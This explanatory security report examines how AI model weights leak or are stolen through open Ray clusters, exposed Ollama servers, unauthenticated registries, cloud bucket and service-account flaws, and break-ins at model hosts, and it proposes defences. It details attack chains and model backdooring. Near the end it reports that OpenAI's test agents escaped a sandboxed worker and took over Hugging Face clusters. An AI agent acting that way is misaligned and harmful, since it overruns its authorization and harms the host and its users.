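Anyscale's argument holds for a cluster on a private network where everyone is already entitled to run programs. It rests on the same assumption as the "trusted environment" in MongoDB's old manual, which stops being true when someone puts the machine on the internet. Oligo found that many ready-made set-ups for Ray on cloud machines had the dashboard listening on all network interfaces. The industry experts it spoke to didn't know that the dashboard had a job interface. Someone might therefore open what seems to be a page of charts to colleagues without realising that it also accepts programs.

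The dispute also made the problem harder to notice. The American government's National Vulnerability Database entry, *CVE-2023-48022 Detail*, is labeled "Disputed" and records Anyscale's position that the report is irrelevant because Ray isn't meant for use outside a strictly controlled network. Oligo cites a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 but says many scanning programs ignore disputed entries. Google's database of flaws in open-source software did not include this one when Oligo looked. There was no corrected version to install, so a company could keep Ray up to date and still have an open cluster. Oligo called the flaw a "shadow vulnerability" and named it ShadowRay.

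### What the ShadowRay attackers took

MITRE's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attacks, dates the first campaign against Ray clusters from September 2023 to March 2024. The starting date is uncertain because it is based on an internet address the attackers used, which had been accepting connections since 5 September 2023. The first cryptocurrency-mining program that Oligo noticed was installed on a victim's machine on 21 February 2024.

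Oligo found hundreds of compromised clusters, including some at medical companies, video analytics firms and universities. Most contained programs that mine cryptocurrency or reverse shells, which are connections that let an attacker type commands on the victim's machine. Oligo estimated that the hardware at risk was worth almost a billion dollars.

Oligo says any attacker on these clusters could have copied the models, but it documents no case in which someone took one. The job histories on some clusters showed that attackers had read the file of password hashes, which are scrambled passwords that a thief can try to guess on his own computer. Oligo also found database credentials, login keys for other machines, and keys to accounts at OpenAI, Stripe, Slack and Hugging Face. Any attacker on those clusters could have copied these keys. The Hugging Face keys gave access to private repositories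 and let their holder replace the models there.

*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), another Oligo report, revealed a second campaign in November 2025, run by a new group of attackers that may have been active since September 2024. The group sent a small test program to Ray servers across the internet, and every server that ran it sent back a reply. The group then used Ray's scheduling to install a miner on each node, and used the captured clusters to look for more. To avoid notice, it limited the miners to about 60% of the processors and hid their use of graphics chips from the dashboard. GitLab, a site for storing code, removed the group's files on 5 November, and the group was using GitHub by the 10th. When GitHub blocked the group's account there on the 17th, the group opened another within two hours.

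Lumelsky and Elbaz put the number of Ray servers exposed to the internet at more than 230,000, up from a few thousand at the time of the first report. They also give the figure as "over 200,000" and say that some of these servers are honeypots, which are decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. They confirm only that a portion of the servers were vulnerable or already compromised, so the total is not a count of victims. The size of the increase is also uncertain, because they call it tenfold in a chart caption, which would imply a starting point of around 20,000 rather than a few thousand.

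The attackers took the credentials for a MySQL database, which gave them full control of the data behind a working application. On some machines, Lumelsky and Elbaz found files containing the weights of companies' own models. They write that the attackers "could steal them". One server was connected to a 240 GB archive of source code, models and datasets that a company had built up over several years. Copying the archive at 1 gigabit a second would take 32 minutes. On another machine, a reverse shell was open for 22 hours.

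Neither report shows that anyone copied a model. Mining is the simpler crime because it makes money immediately, while a thief has to sell or use a stolen model to profit from it. But the reports are only weak evidence that no models were stolen, because Ray's job history lists the programs people submit and may not include what an attacker types through a reverse shell. Lumelsky and Elbaz write that the attackers in the first campaign took data from live AI workloads, but they don't say what kind of data.

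### What Ray's defaults are now

Anyscale took almost two years to deliver the login it had promised. Saglam (2025) announced it in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, three days after the second ShadowRay report, though the work must have begun earlier. Every machine in a cluster and every user who connects to it now share one token, a long random string that serves as a password, and Ray rejects requests that don't include it.

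Version 2.52.0 introduced the token in November 2025 but left it off by default. Saglam's announcement had called the feature "opt-out", which would mean it was on unless the user disabled it, but Ray's developer page *Token Authentication* still gave the default as "disabled" in May 2026. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* treated this default as a vulnerability in its own right, with a score of 9.3. The CVE Program, which runs the catalogue, rejected the entry. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-34351*, the program found that the default was not a valid vulnerability under the vendor's own security model and that the entry conflicted with the older, disputed one.

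A separate flaw soon showed that a login can matter even when Ray accepts only local connections. *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026) explains that a malicious web page could submit a program to Ray through a developer's browser, which could reach the job interface because it ran on the same machine. Version 2.52.0 fixed the flaw. A token would also have stopped the attack, because the page could neither read nor guess it. On 17 August 2026 CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are exploiting and gave federal agencies three days to fix it.

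Ray 2.59, released on 2 October 2026, was the first version to turn the login on by default, but only for some clusters. According to Ray's documentation, a Python script that starts a cluster on its own machine now creates a token automatically. If an engineer starts the main node by hand and no token exists, Ray logs a warning but still runs without a login. Version 2.61 makes the login the default for every cluster, including those that span several machines. According to Ray's development documentation, a main node without a token will then not start unless the user has deliberately turned the login off. In late 2026 the newest version on PyPI, the site from which most Python users install software, was 2.60.1, so clusters that span several machines were still open by default.

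Old versions, with the old behaviour, will stay in use for some time. Versions 2.53 to 2.58 accounted for more than half of all Ray downloads in the three months to early October 2026, according to the download counts in pepy.tech's *ray*. Many of these downloads are automated, and version 2.59 had only just come out. But version 2.55.1 had almost twice as many downloads as the newer 2.58.0, which suggests that many users stay with a version that works.

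### Where Ollama listens

Ollama is a free program that makes it easy to run a language model at home. The user installs it and names a model, and Ollama downloads the model from a registry and runs it. Other programs on the machine, such as a chat window or code editor, send it requests over a network interface.

According to its documentation, Ollama listens by default on 127.0.0.1, the numerical address of localhost, so only programs on the same computer can connect. The OLLAMA_HOST setting can change this address. Elastic's *Ollama API Accessed from External Network*, a rule for detecting suspicious connections, gives the same default. Some secondary accounts wrongly describe this interface as open to the world by default.

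Container images may explain the disagreement, since they can open Ollama to the network as they do MongoDB. An example command in Ollama's FAQ starts a container and connects its port to the same port on the host machine, which normally opens that port on all the machine's network interfaces. Someone who installs Ollama this way on a rented server may put it on the internet without changing OLLAMA_HOST, as they would have to with the ordinary program.

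People change this setting for sensible reasons, such as using a laptop to run a model on a desktop computer with a good graphics chip. On a home network, the router usually keeps strangers out. On a machine with a public address, the same change lets anyone on the internet connect, because Ollama has no login of its own.

Users have been asking for Ollama to add a login since October 2023, according to *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* by LeakIX, a company that scans the internet for exposed systems. In September 2024 a volunteer supplied working code for one. Ollama's founder turned it down and suggested putting Ollama behind a proxy, a separate program that checks passwords before passing requests on. He later explained that users need many kinds of login, so Ollama should focus on serving requests and leave the checking to established proxies. A collaborator rejected another request in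 January 2025 for similar reasons.

LeakIX calls this "negligence" and compares Ollama to the early versions of MongoDB and Redis. The comparison is a little unfair, because those versions accepted outside connections by default. Ollama is closer to MongoDB since version 3.6, which by default accepts only local connections and requires no login. Its maintainers can say, as MongoDB's founder did, that a user who opens the network has made a choice. LeakIX is more convincing about what Ollama could do next. It proposes a single password setting and about twenty lines of code to check it, which would not affect people who use a proxy. At the time of LeakIX's report, Ollama didn't warn users who opened it to all interfaces, and it had no equivalent of Redis's protected mode.

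### How an open server gives away its models

An Ollama server answers questions and manages the models on its disk through the same interface. Its owner can list the models and their sizes, download new ones, delete old ones, and upload a model to a registry to share it or use it elsewhere. On an open server a stranger can do all of this too, and LeakIX warns that he can use the functions for moving models to and from registries to steal the weights. He then has a copy of the model itself and doesn't need to imitate it by collecting its answers.

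Suppose the insurer puts the compressed 35 GB version of its claims model on an open Ollama server. A stranger who only wants free computing power sends it questions, which keeps the graphics chip busy, slows answers for the insurer's own staff and raises the electricity or cloud bill. Somebody may notice, and closing the server ends the theft. A stranger who wants the model itself can copy it in under five minutes at 1 gigabit a second, without using the graphics chip or interrupting the model, and still has the copy after the insurer closes the server. According to LeakIX, Ollama doesn't log requests by default, so the insurer may have no record of the visit.

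The two thefts also appeal to different people. Computing time is useful to anyone who wants to query a model or mine cryptocurrency, and any server with a good chip can provide it. Stealing a model is worthwhile only if the owner has put one on the server that the thief can't get for free.

A stranger can alter the models too. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, a security researcher's newsletter by insecurestack, describes a test on the researcher's own server in which Ollama deleted a model without asking for credentials. The same interface lets a visitor create a model with instructions they choose. Changed instructions are harder to notice than a missing model, and the newsletter describes them as the neglected part of the problem. It also reports that Tenable, a maker of scanning software, gives open access to Ollama the maximum severity score of 10. Elastic rates its alert for outside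 connections only "medium", perhaps because some of those connections come from the owner.

### Why the counts of open Ollama servers differ

Published counts of Ollama servers on the internet range from about a thousand to 300,000. Cisco Talos, the research group of a network equipment maker, published the lowest count, and the security company Cyera published the highest. SentinelLABS, another company's research group, counted 175,000 with Censys, which scans the internet continuously.

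| Who counted | Date | Servers | Method or scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco Talos | September 2025 | 1,139 | one Shodan search |
| SentinelLABS and Censys | January 2026 | 175,000 | all hosts seen over 293 days |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | 12,269 | servers that its scanner found open without a login |
| insecurestack | April 2026 | over 25,000 | the same Shodan search as Cisco Talos |
| Cyera | May 2026 | about 300,000 | exposed servers worldwide |

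Much of the gap between 175,000 and 25,000 could come from the length of the observation. A Shodan search shows roughly how many servers are visible at one time. A count over 293 days also includes servers that appeared for a week and vanished, and it counts a machine twice if its address changes. If $N$ servers are visible at any moment and each keeps its address for $T$ days on average, the number of different addresses seen over $D$ days is about

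$$N\left(1+\frac{D}{T}\right)$$

With $N = 25{,}000$ and $D = 293$, the formula gives 175,000 if servers keep their addresses for an average of 49 days, which is plausible for rented machines and home connections. The two counts could therefore describe the same population, though the calculation doesn't prove this.

Talos and the insecurestack newsletter ran the same Shodan search seven months apart, and the later search returned 22 times as many results. Some of the growth is probably because Shodan has become better at recognising Ollama. The newsletter doubts that this can explain all of it, and points to cloud companies that advertise servers for running one's own models.

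Not every server that a scan finds is open. In one scan of some 5,200 servers, only 31%, or about 1,600, answered without a login. The others may have been behind a proxy that required a password, or may not have been working. LeakIX counted only servers that it found open, which is one reason its figure is about half of Shodan's two months later. Cyera's 300,000 is best read as an upper figure for exposure. If 31% of those servers were open, the total would be 93,000, but nobody has shown that the same percentage applies to both scans. LeakIX's 12,269 is the most direct evidence of how many servers would let a stranger copy a model at a given moment, but it is probably too low, since no scanner finds everything.

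### Flaws that a login would have kept out of reach

LeakIX points out that anyone on the internet can also try every newly discovered flaw on an Ollama server that has no login. A 2024 flaw, CVE-2024-37032, let attackers plant files on a server and take it over if the server downloaded a model from a registry they controlled. About 1,000 of the 12,269 open servers were still running vulnerable versions in 2026.

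CVE-2026-7482, a more recent flaw, leaked the contents of an Ollama server's memory. An inference server's memory holds the weights of the model in use, the questions people are asking it, and often the credentials the program received at startup. Stealing 35 GB of weights this way would be clumsy, because the thief would have to collect and reassemble a great many fragments. A credential such as an access key is a few dozen characters long and fits in a single fragment. If the key gives access to the registry that stores the model, the thief can download the whole file. Updating the server fixes the flaw, but a leaked key keeps working until the owner replaces it.

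### Whether there is anything to steal

Most people who run Ollama use models that anyone can download for free, so these servers may hold few models worth stealing. In April 2026, insecurestack examined 254 servers in the European Union and found that the three most common models were public ones from the Llama, SmolLM and GLM families. At any given time, only 8 to 12% of the servers had a model loaded and in use.

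But a list of the most common models can't show how many private ones there are, because a company's own fine-tuned model sits on one server or a handful and will never be among the top three. If, for example, 1% of the servers held such a model, there would be only two or three in a sample of 254, and about 120 among LeakIX's 12,269 open servers. Neither insecurestack nor LeakIX gives the real share.

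LeakIX reports finding private fine-tuned models that "represent months of training work" alongside public ones, but doesn't say how many or how it recognised them. A stranger who lists the models on a server sees their names and sizes, which don't reliably show whether a model has been fine-tuned. Ollama lets a user combine a public model with a few lines of instructions and save the result under a new name, so "claims-assistant" may be an ordinary Llama with added instructions. A fine-tuned model may also have kept the name of the public model it came from. To check, someone would have to copy the model and compare its weights with the public version.

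The objection is much weaker for Ray. People use Ollama mainly to run finished models, but they use Ray to train them, and the checkpoints on a training cluster often exist only inside the company. Lumelsky and Elbaz found such private models on machines that attackers already controlled.

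## Models taken from registries, storage buckets and cloud platforms

Companies also keep finished models in registries and storage buckets, which don't run the models but send files to any account with permission. A thief who gets that permission can download a model without taking over a machine. Most of what the public knows about this route comes from security researchers rather than from break-ins such as the 2026 ones at the hosting companies Hugging Face and Fireworks AI. Researchers can prove that a stranger could have copied a model, but they can seldom tell whether anyone did.

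### Container registries without a login

A container image, the kind of ready-made package many developers use to install MongoDB or Ollama, consists of layers. Each layer is one change to the package, such as an added file or a new setting (de Oliveira and Fiser, 2023, *Exposed Container Registries*). The lowest layer might hold a small version of Linux, the next one Python, and the top one the company's own program. A program in an image runs the same way on any machine because the image includes everything the program depends on.

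Engineers pack a model into a container image with the library it was trained with, because the model may fail or give different answers with a newer version. Some tools do this automatically. Seldon Core, a program for putting models into service, converts a model into a container image, according to *From MLOps to MLOops* (2024), a study of machine-learning platforms by JFrog, which sells registry software. Anyone who downloads such an image gets the model with it. Deleting the model later may not help, because a file added in one layer of the image and deleted in the next is still stored in the first.

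Cloud providers run registries for their customers, but many companies run their own. Docker's free registry program requires no login unless the person installing it sets one up. De Oliveira and Fiser, researchers at Trend Micro, looked for registries that customers had installed on rented cloud machines. They downloaded 20,503 images (9.31 TB) from 197 registries without entering a password. Five months earlier, Aqua Security's *Aqua Nautilus Discovers 250 Million Artifacts Exposed via Misconfigured Registries* (2023) had reported 65,600 exposed container images.

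In a later study, *Silent Sabotage*, the two Trend Micro researchers, Oliveira and Fiser, scanned every public IPv4 address and found 8,817 registries that were supposed to be private but required no login. They analysed 3,579 of them and found 480 AI-related images containing 1,453 different models, almost half of them in the ONNX format. According to PromptRiskDB's *AI Model Tampering via Supply Chain Attack*, a copy of a case record from MITRE's catalogue of attacks, the models recognised identity documents, faces and objects or processed language. The record combines the two studies and wrongly includes the 20,000 images from 2023 in the later scan.

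Oliveira and Fiser stress that they found no AI images in 2023. The first sample was much smaller, but that alone hardly explains the zero, because at the later rate of one AI image for every seven or eight registries, its 197 registries should have held about 26. But a company with one AI image probably has several, so a few owners may account for much of the later count, and the first sample could have missed such owners by chance.

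Some of the open registries belonged to companies that sell AI surveillance to cities, and the images in them included models for face recognition and traffic inspection. Oliveira and Fiser write that they found the openings before criminals used them, but they don't explain how they know. They list missing access logs among the common faults of registries, and an owner without logs can't tell who has downloaded an image.

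A login on the registry, or a firewall rule that admitted only the company's own machines, would have stopped this kind of copying. Oliveira and Fiser advise owners to require a login from the start, even for a test installation.

### Replacing a model instead of copying it

A stranger who can write to a registry can also replace its models. About 71% of the open registries (6,259) appeared to accept uploads. Oliveira and Fiser inferred this from the registries' responses to their requests, without uploading anything. An independent researcher they cite did upload harmless images and succeeded in 3,719 of 4,569 open registries, or 81%, so the 71% estimate is unlikely to be much too high.

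Machines usually request an image by its name and a tag, such as "latest". If an attacker uploads an altered image under the same name and tag, the next machine to request that image gets the altered version. Many companies install new versions automatically, so the altered image can be installed without an employee making a mistake at that point.

The spam filter from the first section shows why an altered model can be hard to detect. A spammer with write access could add a third feature, $t$, which is 1 if the message contains a nonsense word of his choice and 0 otherwise:

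$$s = 1.2\,x_1 + 1.6\,x_2 - 10\,t - 5$$

The altered filter scores messages without the word the same as before, so tests that don't include the word won't reveal the change. The spammer then puts the word in all his messages. ONNX files are suited to this attack because an attacker can edit the model's calculations as well as its weights, and the format has no built-in signature to prove who made the file. Oliveira and Fiser copied, altered and re-uploaded an ONNX model in a mock-up they built. They report no case of an altered model in a real company's registry.

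Other formats allow a cruder attack. A file in Python's pickle format can contain code that runs as soon as someone loads the model, and JFrog found that most model formats in use had a similar weakness. An attacker who replaces such a file with a malicious one can take control of the inference server and copy any other models and credentials stored there.

Signatures and checksums can protect a model from tampering but not from copying. The owner can sign the model with a private key after training and have the inference server check the signature before loading it. A checksum, a short fingerprint calculated from the file, also works if the owner keeps it separately from the model, because an attacker who can replace the model in a registry can also replace a checksum stored beside it.

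### Uploads that went to a stranger's bucket

Two flaws in Vertex AI, Google's platform for training and deploying models, could have made customers send their models to a thief. Both became public in 2026. Bucket names are unique across all Google Cloud customers, and whoever first creates a bucket with a given name owns it. If a customer uploaded a model without choosing a bucket, Google's software library generated a bucket name from the customer's project ID and region.

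Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that an attacker who knew the project ID could create that bucket first, in his own project. The library then sent the model there without checking who owned the bucket. The attacker could swap the model for one that ran his code on the machines serving the victim's models.

According to The Hacker News' *Google Vertex AI SDK Flaw Let Attackers Hijack Model Uploads* (2026), the attacker needed no account in the victim's project, only a project of his own and the victim's project ID, which is often public. The attack worked only if the customer did not yet own the default bucket and had not chosen another one. Unit 42 saw no sign that anyone had used the attack.

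Google fixed the flaw in two steps. Version 1.144.0 of the library, released on 31 March 2026, added a random identifier with about $5 \times 10^{36}$ possible values to the bucket's name. Version 1.148.0, released on 15 April, also checks who owns the bucket, which protects the customer even if the name leaks. Because the faulty code runs on customers' own machines, The Hacker News advised customers to check the version in every notebook and training job as well as in finished services.

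The earlier flaw, in a part of the platform called Vertex AI Experiments, also came from predictable bucket names. *CVE-2026-2473 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, says an attacker without a login could have stolen models, tampered with them and run code in customers' environments. Customers did not need to do anything in response, according to *CVE-2026-2473*, a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, dated 20 February 2026.

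### A signed link to 38 terabytes

A leaked link can let a stranger into storage that its owner believes is private. In 2020 Microsoft researchers published a link for downloading image-recognition models from Azure, the company's cloud. Three years later the security company Wiz discovered that the link also opened 38 TB of private files in the same storage account, which *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* describes.

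The researchers had used a signed link, which Azure calls a SAS token. It states which files it opens, what the holder may do with them and when it expires. It also contains a signature calculated from those statements and the account key, a secret that controls the whole storage account:

$$\text{signature} = \mathrm{HMAC}(\text{account key};\ \text{scope},\ \text{permissions},\ \text{expiry})$$

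HMAC is a standard function whose result nobody can forge without the key. When a request arrives, Azure recomputes the link's HMAC signature and allows access if the two signatures match. Changing the link's expiry date makes the signature invalid. But this check can't detect whether a correctly signed link grants more access than its author intended.

| Setting | What sharing the models required | What the link granted |
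|---|---|---|
| Scope | the public models | the entire storage account |
| Permissions | read | full control, including overwriting and deleting |
| Expiry | a date at which someone would review it | 6 October 2051 |

The link was originally set to expire on 5 October 2021. The day after it expired, someone extended it by thirty years, presumably because the download had stopped working. The link stayed open until June 2023, almost three years after its publication.

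Microsoft's administrators could not find the link by inspecting the storage account. A user's browser calculates the link's signature, so Azure keeps no list of the links users create. Cancelling one link of this type means replacing the account key, which breaks every other link signed with that key. Administrators can log the use of such links, but they have to turn on logging for each storage account separately, and logging a busy account can be expensive.

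Microsoft had a program that searched its public code for exposed links. Microsoft (2023) admitted that the program had found this one, but that the finding had been wrongly marked as a false alarm. The company cancelled the link two days after Wiz reported it. It also maintained that Azure had no security flaw, which is true in the sense that the link worked exactly as it was configured. But administrators had no list of such links where they could have noticed that the configuration was wrong.

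The private files included backups of two former employees' computers, which contained passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. Microsoft said the link had exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk. Neither company mentions a secret model among the files. Copying all 38 TB would have taken three and a half days at 1 gigabit a second, but a thief could have copied the passwords in moments and tried them elsewhere.

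Because the models were in the pickle format, an attacker could have used the link's permission to overwrite files to plant code in them. Outsiders who followed Microsoft's own download instructions would then have run that code. In 2025, Trend Micro described a similar risk outside machine learning, where the same kind of link, also with excessive permissions, could have let attackers replace releases of Microsoft's PC Manager program.

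Microsoft recommends that links last an hour or less, give access to as few files as possible and allow only the necessary operations. An hour is too short for a public download meant to stay available for years. Wiz's advice to keep public files in a separate storage account suits such downloads better, because a link that covers too many files then exposes only files the company has already published. The link should still be read-only, to prevent tampering.

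### Jobs that inherit a service's permissions

A low-privilege account can be enough to steal a model if the platform runs the user's program under a more powerful account. Cloud platforms give programs their own accounts, called service accounts. Google creates and manages some of these, called service agents, so that products such as Vertex AI can work with a customer's files. Unit 42's *ModeLeak* describes two ways to misuse them, which the researchers tried in their own project.

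The first used a custom job, which is the customer's own code for training or adjusting a model. Vertex AI ran the job as a service agent, which by default could read, change and delete every storage bucket in the project and read every table in BigQuery, Google's system for analysing large datasets. The researchers needed only permission to create custom jobs. At the insurer, a trainee who could start training runs but couldn't open the claims letters could have written a job that opened them for him.

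In the second attack, the researchers exported a harmless model, replaced its container image with one that opened a reverse shell, then imported and deployed the modified model. The service account behind the shell could not create or change anything, but it could list the other deployed models, including some from other teams in the same project, and download their images. The researchers then found storage buckets containing the files of every deployed model and copied those files too.

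The files included adapters for language models. Google had greyed out the export button for these models in its web interface, but the service account could still read the files. An adapter holds the extra weights produced by training a model on a customer's data. LoRA, a common technique, leaves the original table of weights unchanged and trains two narrow tables whose product is added to it. For a table of 8,192 by 8,192 weights, these might measure 8,192 by 16 and 16 by 8,192. Together they contain 262,144 weights, about 0.4% of the 67 million in the original, so an adapter is quick to copy even if the model is very large.

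An adapter's value to a thief depends on whether he can also get the original model, although Unit 42 calls adapters "an invaluable target". If the insurer had adapted a published model, a thief could combine the adapter with a free copy and run the insurer's model in full. An adapter for one of Google's secret models would be much less useful, because the thief would have no model to attach it to. He could still study the adapter for traces of the training data.

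The second attack also works without an account. An attacker can upload a poisoned model to a public site and wait for an employee with permission to deploy models to download and deploy it. Once deployed, the poisoned model lets the attacker copy all the others.

Google fixed both flaws, but researchers found similar excessive permissions in newer parts of the platform. In *Double Agent*, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) showed that default settings let users with few rights take over service agents in Agent Engine, which runs AI agents, and in Google's hosted version of Ray. In March 2026, Unit 42 reported that an agent deployed on Agent Engine also had excessive default permissions. According to TechRadar, Google responded by changing its documentation and urging customers to supply their own service accounts. This protects only customers who follow the advice, because the rest keep the default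 account.

Giving each job its own service account, with access only to the data and models it needs, stops these attacks. Unit 42 also recommends separating test environments from production and letting very few people deploy models where sensitive ones are kept. If the insurer tested unknown models in a project that contained nothing else, a poisoned model could copy very little.

### From a stolen credential to the registry

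A thief with the right stolen credential can download a model through the platform's normal functions. IBM's X-Force Red, a team that attacks clients' systems with their permission, published two studies of this in 2025. *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, by Hawkins and Thompson, describes copying models from Microsoft's Azure ML and Google's Vertex AI and a dataset from BigML. *Becoming the trainer*, by Hawkins, adds attacks on MLflow, a popular free registry, and Amazon's SageMaker. Hawkins says his team has used the attacks in the second study on clients, but he doesn't say how often they succeeded.

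One scenario begins with a phishing message. The attacker moves from the first infected computer to a data scientist's workstation, where he finds the login for Azure ML. There he opens a notebook, a document that mixes code with notes and results, and finds the password for MLflow written in the code. He logs in, lists the models and downloads the one he wants. He does not exploit any flaw in the machine-learning software. In other scenarios, the attacker finds the first credential in a public code repository. It may be a BigML key, which never expires.

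A registry may store only a model's name, version and location, while the file is in a storage bucket. On SageMaker, an attacker therefore needs permission to read both the registry and Amazon's storage service, S3. Companies may grant read-only access freely because it can't break anything, but it is all an attacker needs to steal a model. To tamper with the model, the attacker also needs permission to write to the bucket, but not to the registry. The registry entry is then unchanged but points to an altered file.

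Each step can leave an entry in the logs:

| What the attacker does | Amazon SageMaker | Azure ML | MLflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks for models | ListModels, DescribeModel | reads of the model and datastore records | searches of model versions |
| Downloads a file | GetObject | GetBlob | requests to get an artifact |
| Uploads an altered file | PutObject | PutBlob | no search given |

For SageMaker, Hawkins proposes an alarm when the same account, from the same address, looks for models, checks whether a bucket keeps old versions of its files (GetBucketVersioning) and downloads a file, all within 24 hours. If the account then uploads a file (PutObject), the attacker may have replaced the model. Hawkins and Thompson complained in January 2025 that there were few public rules for detecting such misuse. IBM's *Becoming the Trainer* (2025), the slides for a conference talk, lists rules for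 Azure ML and SageMaker among its new results.

Logs may omit the most important entry, the download. Amazon's audit log doesn't record downloads from buckets unless the customer turns this on and pays for it. Hawkins and Thompson advise Vertex AI customers to turn on data access logs, and MLflow needs extra settings before it keeps a suitable log. Even in a complete log, a data scientist who looks up a model and downloads it for a legitimate experiment can leave the same entries as a thief. If twenty employees each do this twice a week, a rule that flags this pattern could raise forty false alarms a week. An unfamiliar address or an account that downloads every model in turn is better evidence of theft. The alarm may also come too late if the model takes only minutes to copy.

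IBM recommends multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. This stops a thief who has only the password, but not the phishing method in IBM's Azure scenario, in which the attacker starts a login on his own machine and persuades the victim to enter the resulting code on Microsoft's real login page. The victim passes the security checks, and the attacker receives the access token. If storage accepted requests only from the company's network, he couldn't use this token on his own machine. But if he controls the victim's workstation, the remaining protection is to limit how many models that employee's account can open.

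Some platforms don't require a credential from an intruder who is already inside the company's network. JFrog studied six popular free platforms and found that three, Seldon Core, MLRun and Metaflow, ran code for anyone who could reach them in their default configuration. Like Ray's developers, their makers left it to users to set up logins and protect the network.

### What encryption of stored files protects against

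Trend Micro and IBM both recommend encrypting stored files. Encryption protects files on a disk stolen from a data centre, and De Oliveira and Fiser write that if someone gained unauthorized access to encrypted data, "they would not be able to read it". But encryption usually doesn't stop a thief who requests the file through the platform, because the platform decrypts it for any request that passes the permission check.

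Azure automatically encrypts everything in its storage, so the 38 TB at Microsoft were encrypted throughout. Anyone with the link still received readable files, because the link itself granted access. A registry without a login would likewise decrypt an image for anyone who requested it. The service accounts in Unit 42's attacks and the stolen credentials in IBM's had permission to read the data. In the attacks that used predictable bucket names, the victim's software sent the model to storage that the attacker owned, where the attacker also controlled the decryption.

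A customer can make encryption more useful by managing the key separately. On Amazon's platform, an account then needs permission to use the key as well as permission to read the bucket. A thief whose credential allowed them only to read the bucket would get an error message instead of the model. But accounts that routinely load models, such as those of data scientists and inference servers, need both permissions, and model thieves look for those accounts. On Azure, the storage service uses the customer's key to decrypt files when it answers requests, so a separate key would not have protected the files from someone with Microsoft's link.

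The insurer could also encrypt the model before uploading it and keep the key off the storage platform. Anyone who downloaded the model through a leaked link or an open registry would then get only unreadable data. The inference server still has to decrypt the model to run it, so an intruder on that machine could take the key or copy the weights from memory.

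## Break-ins at two companies that host models: Hugging Face and Fireworks AI

Many companies upload their models to a host, which stores or runs models for others. A company that secures its own buckets and registries can still lose a model if someone breaks into the host. In 2026 intruders broke into two hosts, Hugging Face in July and Fireworks AI in October. At Fireworks they gained access to the unfinished weights of some customers' models.

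### Why a host concentrates risk

Fireworks runs published models for its customers and lets them train their own versions. When it announced a $1.5 billion investment in July 2026, Fireworks (2026) said that Uber and Shopify train and run custom models on its platform. It has more than 10,000 customers, according to *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by Claims Journal.

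Suppose the insurer stops running its own inference servers and moves the claims model to a host. The host needs the weights to run the model, the claims letters to train the next version, and some of the insurer's credentials. A training job may need to fetch letters from the insurer's storage bucket, and a test job may send the model's answers to another company's model for grading, using a key that the insurer pays for. Such jobs often get their credentials from environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it starts. An intruder who reads these variables can use the credentials to enter the insurer's own systems, where the host's staff can't see him.

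Using a host doesn't necessarily make a break-in more likely for the average customer. Suppose 10,000 companies run their own servers and each has a 2% chance of a break-in in a given year. About 200 will be broken into each year. If all 10,000 instead use a single host with the same 2% chance, and a break-in there exposes everyone, the average is still 200 a year, but all 10,000 are exposed together in one year out of fifty, on average. The host's real chance may be lower, because it can afford better security than most of its customers, or higher, because attackers will put far more work into a target that holds thousands of companies' files.

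Wiz counted at least 14 platforms for building and hosting AI applications that reported security incidents between October and early November 2026, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). The public reports describe attacks on environment variables, especially those holding keys to AI models. Wiz found no flaw common to all the platforms and too little evidence to blame one group. One of the platforms, Zeabur, announced that it would close because of its incident.

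### Hugging Face tokens and secrets before 2026

Hugging Face stores private models for companies as well as public ones. A company's programs use an access token to reach its private models. If an engineer publishes code that contains the token, anyone who finds it can download everything the engineer can.

In late 2023 the security company Lasso Security searched public code on GitHub and Hugging Face and found more than 1,600 tokens that still worked. The tokens gave access to accounts at 723 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and Google. About 650 of the tokens allowed their holder to change files as well as download them, so a stranger could have replaced models that many other people used.

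Companies were still leaking tokens two years later. Wiz found that 65% of 50 leading AI companies had leaked working credentials on GitHub, according to ITPro's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets*. One company had left Hugging Face tokens in a deleted fork, a copy of a code repository that can remain readable after its owner deletes it. The tokens gave access to about a thousand private models. Wiz tried to warn every company, but about half the warnings got no reply or never arrived.

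Customers had leaked those tokens themselves, and Hugging Face could do little beyond revoking them. In 2024 the weak point was Hugging Face's own platform. The platform runs small web applications called Spaces, which people often use to demonstrate a model, and stores the secrets these applications need, such as keys to other services. On 31 May Hugging Face announced that it had detected unauthorised access to Spaces and suspected that someone had read some of the secrets. It revoked the Hugging Face tokens among them and recommended fine-grained tokens, which a user can limit to particular repositories.

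### How a dataset opened Hugging Face's internal systems

The break-in of July 2026 began with a malicious dataset, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026). Users upload datasets for others to download, and Hugging Face's machines process them automatically. This processing should only read data, but the malicious dataset exploited two features that could also run code.

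The first weakness was a loader that ran a program supplied with the dataset. Loaders do this because some datasets come in unusual formats and need their own code to read them. The second was a template in the dataset's configuration. A template is text with blanks that a program fills in, and a vulnerable program runs any instructions written in a blank. The intruders used these weaknesses to run their own code on a processing worker, a machine that prepares datasets.

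They got from the worker's restricted environment into the underlying machine, where they collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud services and clusters. They used these to enter several internal clusters over a weekend. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, they gained administrator rights on multiple clusters in under 13 hours. A shared credential with full administrator rights, described in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, helps explain the speed, because a thief who has it doesn't need to steal a separate one for each cluster.

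The intruders were AI agents that OpenAI was testing at the time, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on 21 July.

### What Hugging Face found afterwards

Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials used by its services. It found no evidence that anyone had altered public models, datasets or Spaces, and its container images and published software packages were clean. An altered model or package would have reached everyone who downloaded it.

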